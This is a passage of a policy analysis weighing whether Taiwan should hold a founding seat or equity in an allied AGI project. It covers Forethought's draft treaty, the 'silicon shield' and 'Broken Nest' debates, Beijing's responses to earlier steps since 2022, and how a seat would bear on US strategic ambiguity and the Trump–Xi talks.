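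Forethought's plan would also let TSMC invest, since the plan is open to companies worth more than $1 trillion, but TSMC would get no vote. Under either plan, a stake held by TSMC would be a poor substitute for one held by Taiwan, because the company would answer to its shareholders, many of them foreign, and could not make the promises that only a government can.

### What Taiwan could ask for

Taiwan has a fair claim to more than the price of its chips. Almost every accelerator in the project would pass through its factories, and the project's success would make those factories a more important target. TSMC profits from selling chips, but a buyer with a near-monopoly on AGI might earn vastly more from using them. Equity would meet this claim better than a founding seat, because founders and later members would share profits on the same terms. Forethought expects a single large training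 run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If the project raised that much, a 5% stake would cost $50 billion, a fifth of what Taiwanese companies promised to invest in the United States in the January 2026 deal. A 20% discount on the stake in return for fabs would be worth $10 billion.

Taiwan could also point to its bargaining power. Forethought includes the chip-making countries partly because they have "hard power" over AI, and suggests that they could press Washington by threatening to withhold equipment or to supply China instead. Forethought wants the other democracies to form a coalition before negotiating with the United States. A coalition that included Taiwan would have much more to bargain with than one that relied on Dutch machines and Korean memory.

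Taiwan could hardly carry out such a threat, though. Belfield notes that America's East Asian allies rely on the US for defence against China, and doubts that the UK or France could replace that protection. The constraint is even stronger for Taiwan, which has no defence treaty and whose people would be the first to suffer if it supplied China's AI industry. Its practical leverage is smaller and less visible. It can approve new processes for Arizona slowly, or enforce export rules less strictly. A seat might persuade Taipei not to do this, but so might lower tariffs or faster arms deliveries.

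From the project's side, a better reason to admit Taiwan is to bind it to specific duties. Forethought hopes the project would put the United States first in line for new chips, persuade TSMC to expand and perhaps reserve the most advanced chips for the project alone. Neither the trade deal nor ordinary contracts can secure all of this, and the draft treaty doesn't either. Under the treaty, members would have to contribute money, services or products, respect the limit on training and follow the project's agreements. But it has no article on who gets chips in a shortage, and countries outside the project would have to respect the training limit anyway to stay in good standing.

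The founders would therefore have to add the duties they wanted from Taiwan, such as giving them a place in the queue for chips during a shortage or moving 2 nm production abroad by set dates. AIT and TECRO could put the same promises in a bilateral agreement. Membership would mainly make those promises harder to abandon. The February trade agreement is easy to leave, while a country that left a multilateral project would damage its relations with several governments at once and might forfeit its equity. MIRI's agreement goes further and makes a departing state spend 12 months helping to neutralise its own AI chip clusters. The risk of losing a $50 billion stake might be enough to make Taiwan keep its promises, and Taiwan would not need to be a founder to hold such a stake.

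The argument from democracy is that including more democratic governments makes it harder for one country to misuse AGI. Forethought reasons that each member would fear losing power to the others and so insist on checks. Taiwan has a well-established democracy and good reason to fear a powerful neighbour. But it is probably the government least able to defy Washington on something important, and the founders' count shows that a tenth founder that always agreed with the United States would add no check. Taiwan would be a more useful check if its vote were secret or if the seat gave it some security that did not depend on the US president's goodwill.

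### What the founders would risk

The simplest objection to giving Taiwan a seat is that it would add few chips, since the project could buy what it needs anyway and membership wouldn't build another packaging line. This seems right as long as the project is content to be one large customer among several. The objection is weaker if the project wants to deny chips to rivals outside China, or to move new processes abroad sooner than the N-2 rule allows, because both depend on Taiwan's government.

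Founding rights would also put some of the project's controls on an island that China might blockade or invade. The encrypted weights would be fairly safe. If unlocking the model took the key parts of seven out of ten founders, an invader that captured Taiwan's part would still need six more, and the other nine founders could unlock the model without Taiwan's. Kill switches would be a greater risk. Forethought wants the leaders of every founding country to have access to them but doesn't specify how many must act together. If one were enough, whoever controlled Taipei could shut down the project's data centres.

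Bostrom describes a safer design in which several countries each hold a cryptographic key and regularly send signed messages to the data centres, which keep running as long as enough messages arrive. If ten countries held keys and the minimum were four messages, seven countries would have to stop sending to shut down the machines, and losing Taiwan would leave nine still able to send. The project could also give Taiwan a founder's vote without putting a data centre there. This risk is therefore a reason to choose the technical rules carefully, but only a weak reason to refuse the seat. Spying is a separate problem. Belfield's solution of keeping the clusters in the United States would reduce the secrets held in Taiwan but not remove the danger of spying.

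Forethought leaves Taiwan out in the hope that China will join. If the founders really want China, this is the most serious objection to giving Taiwan a seat. But they would be giving up a useful founder for an uncertain gain. Bostrom sees only a remote prospect that the United States, China and other leading countries would close their own AI efforts in favour of one joint project. China would also be joining an organisation in which Washington held most of the votes and the founders had the kill switches. The voting rules can't settle whether leaving Taiwan out would change Beijing's mind, because that depends on Chinese policy.

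Even if Taiwan joined later, its membership could make it harder for China to cooperate with the project. Under the draft treaty, a country outside the project loses its good standing, and with it all AI-related trade with the members, if it carries out cyberattacks or other aggressive acts against a member. Once Taiwan had joined as "Chinese Taipei", a blockade of the island would arguably count as an aggressive act. Taiwan's government regularly accuses China of cyberattacks, so on a strict reading China could lose its good standing almost as soon as Taiwan joined. This rule would give Taiwan some protection, which it might value more than a vote. But Beijing would deny that Taiwan is a "member country" and would probably demand an exception before cooperating with the project.

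## Testing whether chip dependence protects Taiwan from attack

Forethought's draft treaty would penalise China for attacking a member, but many people in Taiwan believe their chip industry already protects them, as a "silicon shield". The stronger this shield is, the less Taiwan needs a seat in an allied project and the more reason it has to keep its factories at home. If the shield is weak, the project would be relying on factories that China might attack despite their importance.

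### Addison's two arguments

The idea comes from Craig Addison, a journalist and former editor of an electronics trade magazine, who set it out in his 2001 book *Silicon Shield*. A year earlier, in *A 'Silicon Shield' Protects Taiwan From China*, Addison (2000) argued that Taiwan had become the third-largest maker of information technology hardware and that an attack would cut off much of the world's supply. He thought American companies depended so heavily on that supply that US military action to protect the island was "highly probable". His precedent was the 1991 Gulf War, which he thought had more to do with Kuwait's oil than with its freedom. By May 2001 he was writing in the Taipei Times that American intervention was "certain".

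Addison also expected Beijing to see the danger to China, because Jiang Zemin, then its president, had trained as an engineer and run the electronics ministry. Jiang would know what losing a Taiwanese chip plant would do, even if the generals did not. Over the next decade, Taiwanese companies moved much of their electronics assembly to the mainland. Addison later explained on SemiWiki that this was why the 2009 documentary gave more weight to the harm China would do to its own economy by attacking. Andy Grove of Intel called the result "the computing equivalent of mutually assured destruction", according to the Taipei Times.

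The phrase "silicon shield" thus covers two arguments. The first is that Beijing holds back from attacking Taiwan because it needs the island's chips, and the second is that Washington would defend Taiwan because it needs them too. These arguments rest on different facts, and a policy can strengthen one while weakening the other.

Chip dependence can restrain China from attacking Taiwan only if China buys Taiwanese chips that it cannot replace. Its leaders must also expect an attack to end that supply, care more about losing it than about what they would gain, and expect it to continue if they keep the peace. The last condition comes from the political scientist Dale Copeland, who argues that trade discourages war only while leaders expect to keep their access to it (summarised in Pham and Scholten's *The Chain of Peace*, 2026).

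Chip dependence would lead the United States to intervene only if losing the chips would hurt it badly, a war would hurt it less, and fighting could save the supply. To be deterred, Beijing must believe all this in advance. The comparison with Kuwait is weak because Iraq, unlike China, had no nuclear weapons, and because oil production is easier to restore than chip production. Kuwait was exporting oil again within months of the war, although retreating Iraqi troops had set fire to its wells, while a destroyed chip plant takes years to replace.

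### What China still buys

China imports more than $400 billion worth of chips a year and makes only about 16% of what it needs, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Will China's Reliance on Taiwanese Chips Prevent a War?*, which predates the latest expansion of Chinese production. An article in Asia Times puts Taiwan's share at about one-third. If the same share applies to imports, China buys roughly $130 billion of chips from Taiwan each year. It re-exports many of them inside phones and computers, so losing them would also reduce its export earnings and factory jobs.

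The dependence is much smaller for the chips an AI project needs. In 2020 American export rules led TSMC to stop supplying HiSilicon, the chip-design arm of the Chinese company Huawei and then TSMC's second-largest customer. TSMC soon filled the gap with other orders. In 2021 companies in the PRC provided 10.3% of its revenue, compared with 64% from the American market, according to a chapter by Templeman and Mastro in Diamond, Ellis and Schell's *Silicon Triangle*. The United States has since restricted sales of advanced chips to China much further, with some exceptions for older accelerators.

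These controls weaken Chinese restraint. McKinney (2024), in *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence*, points out that the more chips the United States denies China in peacetime, the less China has to lose in a war. Under Copeland's condition, Chinese leaders who expect the controls to tighten also have less reason to protect a trade that they think is ending. The remaining trade, in ordinary chips for cars, appliances and industrial machines, is large, but these are the chips that Chinese factories can most easily replace.

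Pham and Scholten still think that the shield works, and attribute it to TSMC's dependence on foreign suppliers. Russia could redirect its energy exports after 2022, so its trade did little to prevent the invasion of Ukraine. China could not replace ASML, which has no rival for its most advanced machines, or Japanese chemicals and American design software. If TSMC could run on Taiwanese inputs alone, Pham and Scholten argue, China would have an incentive to seize it. But the United States and its partners already keep ASML's best machines out of China, so they are already imposing part of the punishment they could threaten. They could still threaten to cut off the older machines, spare parts and materials that Chinese factories continue to buy.

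### What a war would cost

In the most widely quoted estimate, Bloomberg Economics put the cost of a war over Taiwan at about $10 trillion, or a tenth of world output. The Lowy Institute notes that this far exceeds the economic toll of the war in Ukraine or of Covid-19. Bloomberg's 2024 study estimated that a war would reduce output in the first year by about 17% in China and 7% in the United States. It estimated that a blockade would reduce output by about 9% in China, 3% in the United States and 5% worldwide. Michèle Flournoy, a former US under secretary of defence, put the first-year cost of destroying TSMC alone at $2 trillion, though only in a remark on a conference panel.

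China would therefore suffer more than twice as much as the United States in proportion to its economy. This only partly supports the argument about Chinese restraint, because the estimates combine lost chips with sanctions, blocked shipping and financial panic, and much of that would follow an attack even if Taiwan made no chips. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of what China would lose from the chips alone, the figure needed to test Addison's argument.

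War games usually start with the attack, so they can't show whether chip dependence would prevent one. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, played out an invasion 24 times for a study published in 2023. Every game began after Beijing had decided to invade, so the players could learn whether Taiwan would survive but not whether chips might have changed the decision. No public survey of experts seems to have isolated the effect of chips. The long peace in the strait is weak evidence that chips deter an attack, because it began decades before Taiwan had a chip industry.

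### Aims older than TSMC

The Council on Foreign Relations, in the same article, objects that Beijing wanted Taiwan long before anyone made chips there. It argues that if Taiwan formally declared independence, China would almost certainly attack regardless of the economic damage. Defense Priorities' *Semiconductors are not a reason to defend Taiwan* (2024) takes a similar view of Beijing and adds that a war between great powers would harm the United States far more than losing the chips would.

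McKinney replies that an old motive does not explain the timing of an attack. China has wanted the island for 75 years but has not invaded because the costs outweighed the benefits, and chips are now part of that balance. Some prominent Chinese figures do take chips into account. In 2022 the economist Chen Wenling called for China to seize TSMC to protect its own industry, though McKinney concedes that such examples may not be conclusive. The reply is logically sound, since any large cost must make an attack somewhat less attractive. But most of the critics' point still holds, because a slightly less attractive attack will not deter a government that believes it is about to lose Taiwan for good.

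A harder objection to the argument about American intervention is that the economic reason to intervene would shrink as soon as an invasion stopped the factories. In 2022 Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said that an invasion would leave the company's factories "non-operable", the Taipei Times reported. That should discourage Beijing from invading to get chips, but it also means that American troops could not save the chip supply by fighting. Washington therefore has a strong reason to promise a defence for the sake of chips before a war, but much less reason to keep that promise once an invasion has begun.

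Unlike an invasion, a blockade would leave the factories standing, so breaking it would restore the supply of chips. This makes American intervention more credible against a blockade than against an invasion, at least as far as chips are the motive.

Konrad Young, a former research director at TSMC, doubts that other countries would send forces for chips alone. In an October 2026 interview reported by NOWnews, Young argued that Taiwan's position in the island chain off the Chinese coast gives allies a separate reason to help. Young added that TSMC dislikes the shield metaphor because a shield is usually the first thing an attacker hits.

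China might also gain control without a war. Townhall's *Whither the Silicon Shield* (2025) argues that believers in the shield overlook Beijing's preferred method, which is to change the island's politics through blockade threats, economic ties and the cultivation of Taiwanese elites. A Baker Institute study of annexation (2024) includes a scenario in which the PRC takes over TSMC by coercion. Neither half of the shield would do much against this, because Beijing would not have to break the supply chain and Washington would have no attack to repel.

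### "Broken Nest"

Some strategists want to turn the likely loss of the factories into a deliberate threat. *Broken Nest* (McKinney and Harris, 2021) argues that Taiwan should plan to destroy TSMC's facilities if China invades, so that China would lose its most important chip supplier by taking the island. McKinney and Harris believe that China could probably conquer Taiwan even if the United States intervened, so they look for penalties that do not depend on American forces.

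The difficulty is making Beijing believe that Taipei would wreck its own economy. McKinney and Harris suggest an automatic mechanism that an invasion would trigger, and American plans to evacuate Taiwan's chip engineers. They cite Sweden, which threatened to disable its iron mines to help deter Germany in the Second World War. They also propose sanctions prepared in advance, guerrilla resistance and Taiwanese missiles aimed at China's chip plants, but admit that none of these would be enough alone.

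The other half of McKinney and Harris's plan, which gets less attention, is to lower what they call China's cost of restraint, meaning how much Beijing dislikes the status quo. The United States would state clearly that it has no plans to support Taiwanese statehood, so that Beijing would not see waiting as losing.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive* argues that destroying TSMC's factories would be pointless because the United States could disable them by refusing parts and service. It also says the idea helps Chinese propagandists, who have used it to accuse Washington of plotting to destroy Taiwan. The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* objects that Taiwan needs its own advanced chips to make missiles during a war. American support for the idea has made suspicion of Washington worse. Elbridge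 Colby, later Trump's nominee for the Pentagon's top policy job, said that the decision to destroy the factories should not be left to Taiwan's government or military, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump nominee favors destroying TSMC fabs if China invades Taiwan*.

McKinney answers that refusing parts is too uncertain a penalty. Chinese engineers have done better than outsiders expected with older lithography machines, and might eventually run the captured ones. McKinney and Harris also argued in Taiwan News that a threat Taiwan can carry out itself has value when people doubt American promises. Disabling the machines remotely may be a gentler method. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML can do this to its most advanced machines, and that the Dutch government had simulated an invasion. McKinney welcomes this option but warns that Taiwan has only 15 undersea cables, which China could cut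 before the signal arrived.

The remote switch avoids most of the practical objections because it spares the buildings and the people inside them. The doubt about Beijing's priorities remains, because losing the factories deters China only if it wants to use them.

### If AI looks decisive

Chinese leaders might instead want to stop others from using the factories. *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025) describes how this could happen. The American lead in AI is narrow and relies on chips made in Taiwan, most of which China cannot get because of export controls. If Chinese leaders came to believe that the United States was about to gain an AI advantage they could never overcome, and that their own efforts were falling short, an attack would offer them both unification and a halt to American computing.

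"Broken Nest" proposes that Taiwan deter an invasion by promising to destroy its chip factories. The promise deters China if it hopes to capture TSMC, but it could tempt China to attack if Beijing wants to even the AI race by denying chips to the United States, since destroying the factories would achieve part of that aim.

To estimate how much China would gain from a halt, suppose the United States and its allies start with five times China's AI computing capacity. On the earlier estimates, their capacity would grow 3.3-fold in a year without a halt and about 1.3-fold with one. The starting ratio and the Chinese growth rates below are illustrative.

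| Case | Allied growth in a year | Chinese growth in a year | Allied lead after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No halt | 3.3× | 2× | 8.3 to 1 |
| Halt, China unaffected | 1.3× | 2× | 3.3 to 1 |
| Halt, China slowed | 1.3× | 1.5× | 4.3 to 1 |
| Halt, China slowed as much as the allies | 1.3× | 1.3× | 5 to 1 |

China would still be behind in every case, but it would have kept the gap from widening. Whether its leaders thought that was worth a war would depend on how they expected the AI contest to unfold. The gain would be small if they expected a slow contest over applications, but even one year's delay could look valuable if they expected the first side past some threshold to win permanently. The last two rows are more realistic than the second, because China would lose foreign memory, machine parts and materials in a war.

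Powers-Riggs and Bresnick are cautious about their argument. They expect politics to remain the main influence on Beijing, and list reasons it might delay an attack, including a weak economy and doubts about the readiness of a military shaken by corruption scandals. China may also regard talk of imminent AGI as hype, since much of its effort goes into robotics and other uses of existing AI. No evidence has emerged that Chinese leaders have considered an attack for this reason. But for the argument to hold, only their beliefs would have to change, and those could change faster than the sources of the chips.

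An allied project could help bring about that change. Forethought's version aims for a near-monopoly on AGI, and almost all of its accelerators would pass through Taiwan, about 160 kilometres from China. Beijing would see that combination whether or not Taiwan had a vote in the project. Offering China a share of the benefits would reduce its motive to attack. Stockpiling finished accelerators outside Taiwan would also reduce it, because an attack would then take longer to affect the project.

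### What fabs abroad change

Chip factories in Arizona do little to weaken China's reason for restraint. China would still depend on Taiwan for the chips it can buy now, and it could not expect American plants to replace them after an attack.

Chips bear more directly on American intervention, and opinion in Taiwan is divided about their effect. *Beyond the Silicon Shield* describes critics who fear that moving too much research and advanced production abroad would remove Washington's reason to care about Taiwan. It also presents the opposite view, that investment on this scale ties the United States more closely to Taiwan. In *Silicon Triangle*, Templeman and Mastro similarly argue that American interests in Taiwan are much older than its chip companies, and that business, research and personal links formed through the chip industry can deepen the American commitment.

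The critics are right that a country with its own chip supply has less economic reason to fight for Taiwan, but this effect is slow. On the earlier projections, Taiwan would still have at least 70% of leading-edge capacity in 2030, and most dies made in Arizona need Taiwanese packaging until new plants open. Backup capacity could also make intervention easier. TSMC makes chips for the F-35 fighter and other American weapons, and a government that can use Arizona's output to replace some of its losses may be more willing to risk a long war. Dmitri Alperovitch, a security analyst, would reduce American reliance on Taiwan without ending it, according to Quartz's *The U.S. and China are in a 'new Cold War'*.

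Young raises the possibility that, with TSMC's Arizona plants running, Washington might destroy the company's plants in Taiwan during an invasion and keep advanced production for itself. Even if Washington has no such plan, the suspicion could make people in Taiwan less willing to resist.

China will have less reason to attack Taiwan to cut off American computing once enough dies and packages come from elsewhere. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick warn that until then, China has a shrinking window in which to act. They doubt that the United States can become meaningfully independent before 2030. That period includes Xi's 2027 target for the military to be ready to invade, a Communist Party congress late that year, and presidential elections in Taiwan and the United States in 2028. Building plants faster, especially packaging plants, shortens the window.

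### What a seat would add

A seat in the project would not change what China buys from Taiwan, so it would not directly give China more reason to refrain from attacking. Supporters who argue that a seat would protect Taiwan have to rely on the prospect of American intervention or help from other members.

The Lowy Institute hopes Taiwan can gain an "AI shield" by becoming indispensable to AI infrastructure, innovation and governance as well as to chips. It argues that this would make threatening the island riskier and allies more likely to act. The argument is plausible for infrastructure, because Taiwan's packaging lines and server companies are difficult to replace. It is not plausible for governance, because Pham and Scholten's test is whether anyone can substitute for what a country provides, and a project could keep voting without Taiwan after an invasion.

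A seat could matter more as a political tie, because members that abandoned a partner would look unreliable to one another and to Beijing. Yet an agreement about AI would not oblige anyone to fight, and Washington could sign it while keeping its strategic ambiguity. A seat would add most if it came with specific commitments, such as sanctions agreed in advance and a joint plan to evacuate engineers. The countries that Forethought wants as founders control many of the machines and materials that Pham and Scholten describe, so they could threaten those sanctions without Taiwan as a member. Evacuation plans and the use of ASML's remote switch would need Taiwan's cooperation, though a bilateral agreement might be enough for both.

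Taipei's better argument is that a seat in the project could make up for the economic motive to defend Taiwan that allies lose as TSMC builds abroad. Goodwill and shared work would replace some of their reliance on its factories. The exchange would be safer if Taiwan secured the tie first, because its bargaining power falls with each new plant in Arizona or Kumamoto. The tie would also have to be strong, and the United States is divided over how far to commit itself. As recently as November 2026, Goldstein warned in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap* that the island's chips could become a trap for Americans.

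A seat could also make Beijing less willing to wait. If Chinese leaders took it as a step towards statehood, it would, in McKinney and Harris's terms, raise the cost of restraint, and Taiwan would need the extra protection just to be as safe as before. Taiwan would run less of this risk if it took part under an agreed name, with an American statement that this implied nothing about sovereignty, than if it had a founding seat.

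## Estimating Beijing's response and the effect on US strategic ambiguity

China could respond to a seat for Taiwan with anything from a spokesman's complaint to a blockade. The best guide is how it responded to earlier steps that raised Taiwan's standing. Since 2022 it has answered some with large military exercises and long trade restrictions, and others, including Taiwan's part in Pax Silica, with little more than public statements.

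### Beijing's record since 2022

In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taipei. China held live-fire drills around the island, summoned the US ambassador and suspended farm imports from Taiwan, according to Vesti, a Bulgarian news site. The drills ended after about a week, but the import bans lasted much longer. Beijing began to readmit Taiwanese pomelos only in September 2024.

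| Step | Beijing's response | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022: Pelosi visits Taipei | exercise; bans on farm imports | exercise about a week; some bans two years or more |
| April 2023: President Tsai Ing-wen meets Pelosi's successor in California | exercise; sanctions on two American groups that hosted her | exercise three days; sanctions open-ended |
| May 2024: Lai Ching-te becomes president | exercise; higher tariffs on 134 Taiwanese products | exercise two days; tariffs had no end date |
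| November 2025: Japan's prime minister suggests Japan might fight over Taiwan | travel warning, seafood ban, limits on exports to Japan | months |
| December 2025: Washington approves an $11 billion arms package | exercise; sanctions on US defence companies | exercise two days; sanctions open-ended |
| Spring 2026: Lai plans a flight to Eswatini | pressure on three African states to close their airspace | until Lai found another route |
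| May 2026: Taiwanese delegates plan to attend a conference in Zambia | pressure on the host government | organisers cancelled the event |

Beijing's military exercises are short, but some are growing more specific. TVB News' *Beijing blasts external interference in name of cross-Strait peace* (2026) describes the December 2025 drill, "Justice Mission 2025", as a simulated blockade of Taiwan's main ports. Economic measures do longer-lasting harm than the exercises and attract less attention abroad.

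Japan's case shows how Beijing treats an ally that talks about fighting over Taiwan. On 7 November 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told parliament that Chinese military action against Taiwan could become a "survival-threatening situation", the legal condition for Japanese forces to fight alongside an ally. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on November 10, 2025* (2025), China's Foreign Ministry treats the remark as a hint of armed intervention. Beijing was still demanding a retraction in mid-January 2026, although Takaichi had made no promise and changed no law.

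Beijing also presses third countries, especially weak ones. Glaser's introduction to *Next-Generation Perspectives on Taiwan* by Feinberg, Ferren and colleagues (2026) gives examples from this year. China persuaded Madagascar, Mauritius and the Seychelles to revoke permission for Lai's aircraft to cross their airspace, which forced him to delay and then reroute his visit to Eswatini. Chinese diplomats also pressed Zambia to bar Taiwanese participants from RightsCon, a conference on digital rights, reportedly using Zambia's debts to China as leverage, and the organisers cancelled the event.

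The Taiwanese participants in RightsCon came from civil society and held no office, so unofficial status gives Taiwan little protection when the host depends on Beijing. Beijing would find it much harder to disrupt an AI project this way if the project met in Washington or The Hague, but one that rotated its meetings among poorer members would face the same problem Zambia did.

### Steps that drew only words

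Beijing's reaction to Taiwan's technology agreements has been much milder. The day after AIT and TECRO signed the January 2026 trade deal, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun opposed "any agreement with sovereign connotations and an official nature" between Taiwan and countries that recognise Beijing (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on January 16, 2026*, 2026). The Taiwan Affairs Office, the Chinese government body that handles relations with the island, called the deal a "letter of capitulation", according to Taiwan Security Monitor, a George Mason University project that translates its briefings. Beijing did not tie any later exercise or trade ban to the deal.

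Taiwan's plans for tighter export controls on AI chips affect China more directly, but here too Beijing has responded only with criticism. Xinhua's *Taiwan's DPP slammed for reported plan to tighten AI chip exports* (2026) reports a June warning that criminal penalties would damage Taiwan's own industry, and an invitation to Taiwanese companies to invest on the mainland. In November another spokeswoman complained that the controls obstructed normal business, according to Xinhua's *Mainland slams Taiwan's DPP authorities for sacrificing island's interests to follow U.S* (2026). When TSMC invested more in its American subsidiary, Beijing called this a "token of allegiance", according to Global Times' *Taiwan island’s DPP authorities assists US in seizing the island’s competitive industries* (2026).

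The response to Pax Silica was similar. Taiwan attended the first summit on 12 December 2025. Twelve days later, according to Taiwan Security Monitor, the Taiwan Affairs Office accused Washington of "providing a stage" for independence supporters and Taipei of selling off its best industries. On 27 January 2026 Washington and Taipei signed the statement in which Taiwan endorsed the group's principles, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan, U.S. hold sixth Economic Prosperity Partnership Dialogue* (2026). The Chinese Foreign Ministry's transcript for the next day, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on January 28, 2026* (2026), covers Korea, Britain and an Australian port but contains no question about Taiwan or Pax Silica. This is weak evidence of indifference, because the ministry can leave questions out of its transcripts.

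The port-blockade drill complicates this account because it began 17 days after the summit. But China announced seven large exercises around Taiwan between August 2022 and December 2025, or about one every 180 days, so there was roughly a 9% chance that one would follow any given event in that period within 17 days. The arms package, which Washington announced less than two weeks before the drill, explains it much better than the summit does. Dawn's *Beijing vows to 'counter' US arms sales to Taipei* (2025) reports that Foreign Minister Wang Yi vowed on 30 December to counter the arms sales.

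Beijing's response to a seat for Taiwan would depend partly on why it holds back on technology. It may care mainly about official status. In that case, its response to Pax Silica was mild because Taiwan did not sign the declaration, and giving Taiwan a vote would end that restraint. Beijing may also want to keep Taiwanese companies friendly, as the June invitation suggests. Or it may have held back because 2026 was an unusual year, when China was hosting the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit and had a trade truce with Washington to protect. If so, the same steps could draw a harsher response in 2027.

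### What ambiguity leaves open

Strategic ambiguity is meant to restrain both Beijing and Taipei. Beijing can't rule out war with the United States if it attacks Taiwan, and Taipei can't count on American help if it provokes a war by declaring independence. The ambiguity covers only whether the United States would use force, so Washington can sell weapons to Taiwan, sign trade deals and hold regular talks with its government without abandoning the policy.

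Presidents can blur the policy just by speaking. In October 2021 President Biden said that the United States had a commitment to defend Taiwan, and the White House then said that policy had not changed. China's Foreign Ministry replied that nobody should expect China to compromise on its sovereignty (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Wang Wenbin's Regular Press Conference on October 22, 2021*). Chinese planners probably have to prepare for American intervention whatever a president says, which limits how much any single statement can change.

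In 2026, by contrast, the doubts were about whether Washington would defend Taiwan. The Pentagon's new defence strategy does not mention the island, according to *Taiwan Affairs Office* (2026), a report from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN. In late November Trump had still not approved the $14 billion arms package that Congress approved in January, according to ABC News' *Xi tells Trump US must do 'the right thing' over Taiwan* (2026). Taiwan's deputy foreign minister said that Washington understood the island's defence needs. If Beijing now thinks that Trump would stay out of a war, a seat for Taiwan that raised Beijing's estimate of American involvement might restore some of the deterrence that ambiguity has lost. But it would do so by tying Washington more closely to Taipei, which is the kind of change that Beijing has punished most severely.

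### Which features would look like a promise to fight

A technology agreement sets out what members share, pay and refuse to sell. The United States could sign one with Taiwan and still stay out of a war without breaking a promise. A security guarantee would oblige it to act if Taiwan were attacked, which would end strategic ambiguity outright. Putting shared assets on the island would create no such obligation, but members would lose those assets in an attack, and Beijing might expect members to defend them.

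Foreign assets alone have not had this effect. Google has run a data centre in Changhua, Taiwan, since 2013, and it is not generally seen as an American commitment to defend the island. A data centre that belonged to several governments, held the weights of the world's most advanced model and had American officials guarding it would be different. The usual comparison is West Berlin in the Cold War, where the Western garrisons were too small to stop a Soviet attack but ensured that American, British and French soldiers would be among the first casualties.

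Still, a data centre would protect Taiwan much less than a garrison would. Its owners could erase the weights and move the work elsewhere within hours, so in a crisis they would probably do that and evacuate their staff. Taiwan would then have made itself a more valuable target without gaining a defender. Forethought's plan divides encrypted weights among the founders, which would give members even less reason to defend the island, because the project could continue without Taiwan's part.

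Some joint security duties, such as vetting staff and reporting cyberattacks, are routine between the United States and countries it has no treaty to defend. But a duty to help protect another member's data centres would come close to a military guarantee, particularly if the agreement did not limit it to cyberattacks. The founders could avoid this by making each member responsible for protecting sites on its own territory.

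Founding status would not create a military duty, but it would fit Beijing's phrase "sovereign connotations" better than anything Taiwan has signed with the United States since 1979. All nine countries on Forethought's founding list recognise Beijing, so they would jointly be doing what the ministry objected to in January.

The percentages below are guesses at the chance that China would hold a large military exercise and cite the arrangement as a main reason. They are rough because no state has tried to give Taiwan a vote in a new multilateral body since 2022.

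| Arrangement | Closest precedent | Chance of an exercise | Other likely responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply only | January 2026 trade deal | under 5% | statements |
| Parallel track | Pax Silica statement | about 5% | statements, perhaps sanctions on a few officials |
| Seat under an agreed name, no assets in Taiwan | none since 2022 | 25% | pressure on the weaker members; limited trade measures |
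| Founding seat, no assets in Taiwan | Pelosi's visit | 60% | trade bans on Taiwan and one or two allies, for months or years |
| Founding seat with weights, data centres and joint defence duties | Pelosi's visit and Takaichi's remark together | 80% | all of these, and a real risk of a partial blockade |

The estimate for an agreed name is the least certain. If Beijing objects mainly to official status, a carefully worded text could bring its response close to the one estimated for the parallel track. If it objects mainly to Lai's government, even a modest name might not help. China also protests guest appearances at foreign conferences, as it did in May when Lai spoke by video to a democracy summit in Copenhagen (CGTN, 2026).

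### Taiwan in the Trump–Xi talks

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November, and planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. According to the Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the results of the first two meetings included new bodies on trade and investment, better communication about AI risks and an extension of the trade truce to 10 January 2027. In September the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI, which Washington calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Beijing calls the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

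At his May summit with Trump, Xi warned that the two countries could "come into conflict" if Trump handled Taiwan badly, ABC News reports. About a week later, Beijing urged Washington to honour its "commitments and statements" from the summit, according to China Daily's *China urges US to handle Taiwan question with utmost prudence* (2026). Beijing may later claim that private assurances bind the United States. Hours before the Shenzhen readout appeared, Taiwan's government said the island was not the focus of the talks, as Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* (2026) recounts. In the readout, Xi urged Trump to do "the right thing", and Trump kept to the older US wording on independence.

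The Shenzhen readout in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) treats AI and Taiwan as separate subjects. On AI, Xi proposed that the two countries guard against safety risks and keep the technology under human control. Nothing public suggests that the dialogue has covered Taiwan's place in an AI project. But a project's founders would be deciding Taiwan's place while the same two leaders were negotiating over tariffs, chips and arms.

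Trump has called arms sales to Taiwan a "negotiating chip", and a seat in an allied AI project would be easier to trade away than arms. Because Taiwan would not yet have the seat, withholding it would not take orders from any factory or require a vote in Congress. One of the Six Assurances of 1982 is that the United States has not agreed to consult Beijing on arms sales to Taiwan, but no such assurance covers membership of an AI body. A president could offer Beijing, perhaps privately, to keep Taiwan out for several years in return for soybean purchases or progress in the AI dialogue.

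Taiwanese scholars have a similar worry about great-power diplomacy more broadly. In EconoTimes' *Taiwan Keeps APEC Seat as Scholars Warn of Great-Power Exclusion* (2026), Tzeng Wei-feng of National Chengchi University points to the meeting of Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin at Shenzhen as a sign that large states may settle smaller countries' affairs without them. Taiwan attended the same APEC summit, under the name it uses there, but had no part in that meeting.

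The risk would be smaller if Taiwan's seat did not depend on Washington alone. If the founding treaty included Taiwan's terms, an American president who wanted to trade the seat away would have to reopen a deal with eight other governments. Taipei should therefore want its place settled before the treaty opens for signature, preferably through a proposal from Japan or the Netherlands. A promise of later admission would leave the seat open to bargaining at every summit until Taiwan was admitted.

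### Would leaving Taiwan out bring China in?

Forethought leaves Taiwan off the founding list because China might then join. This could work only if Beijing wanted to join for other reasons and saw Taiwan's founding seat as the remaining obstacle.

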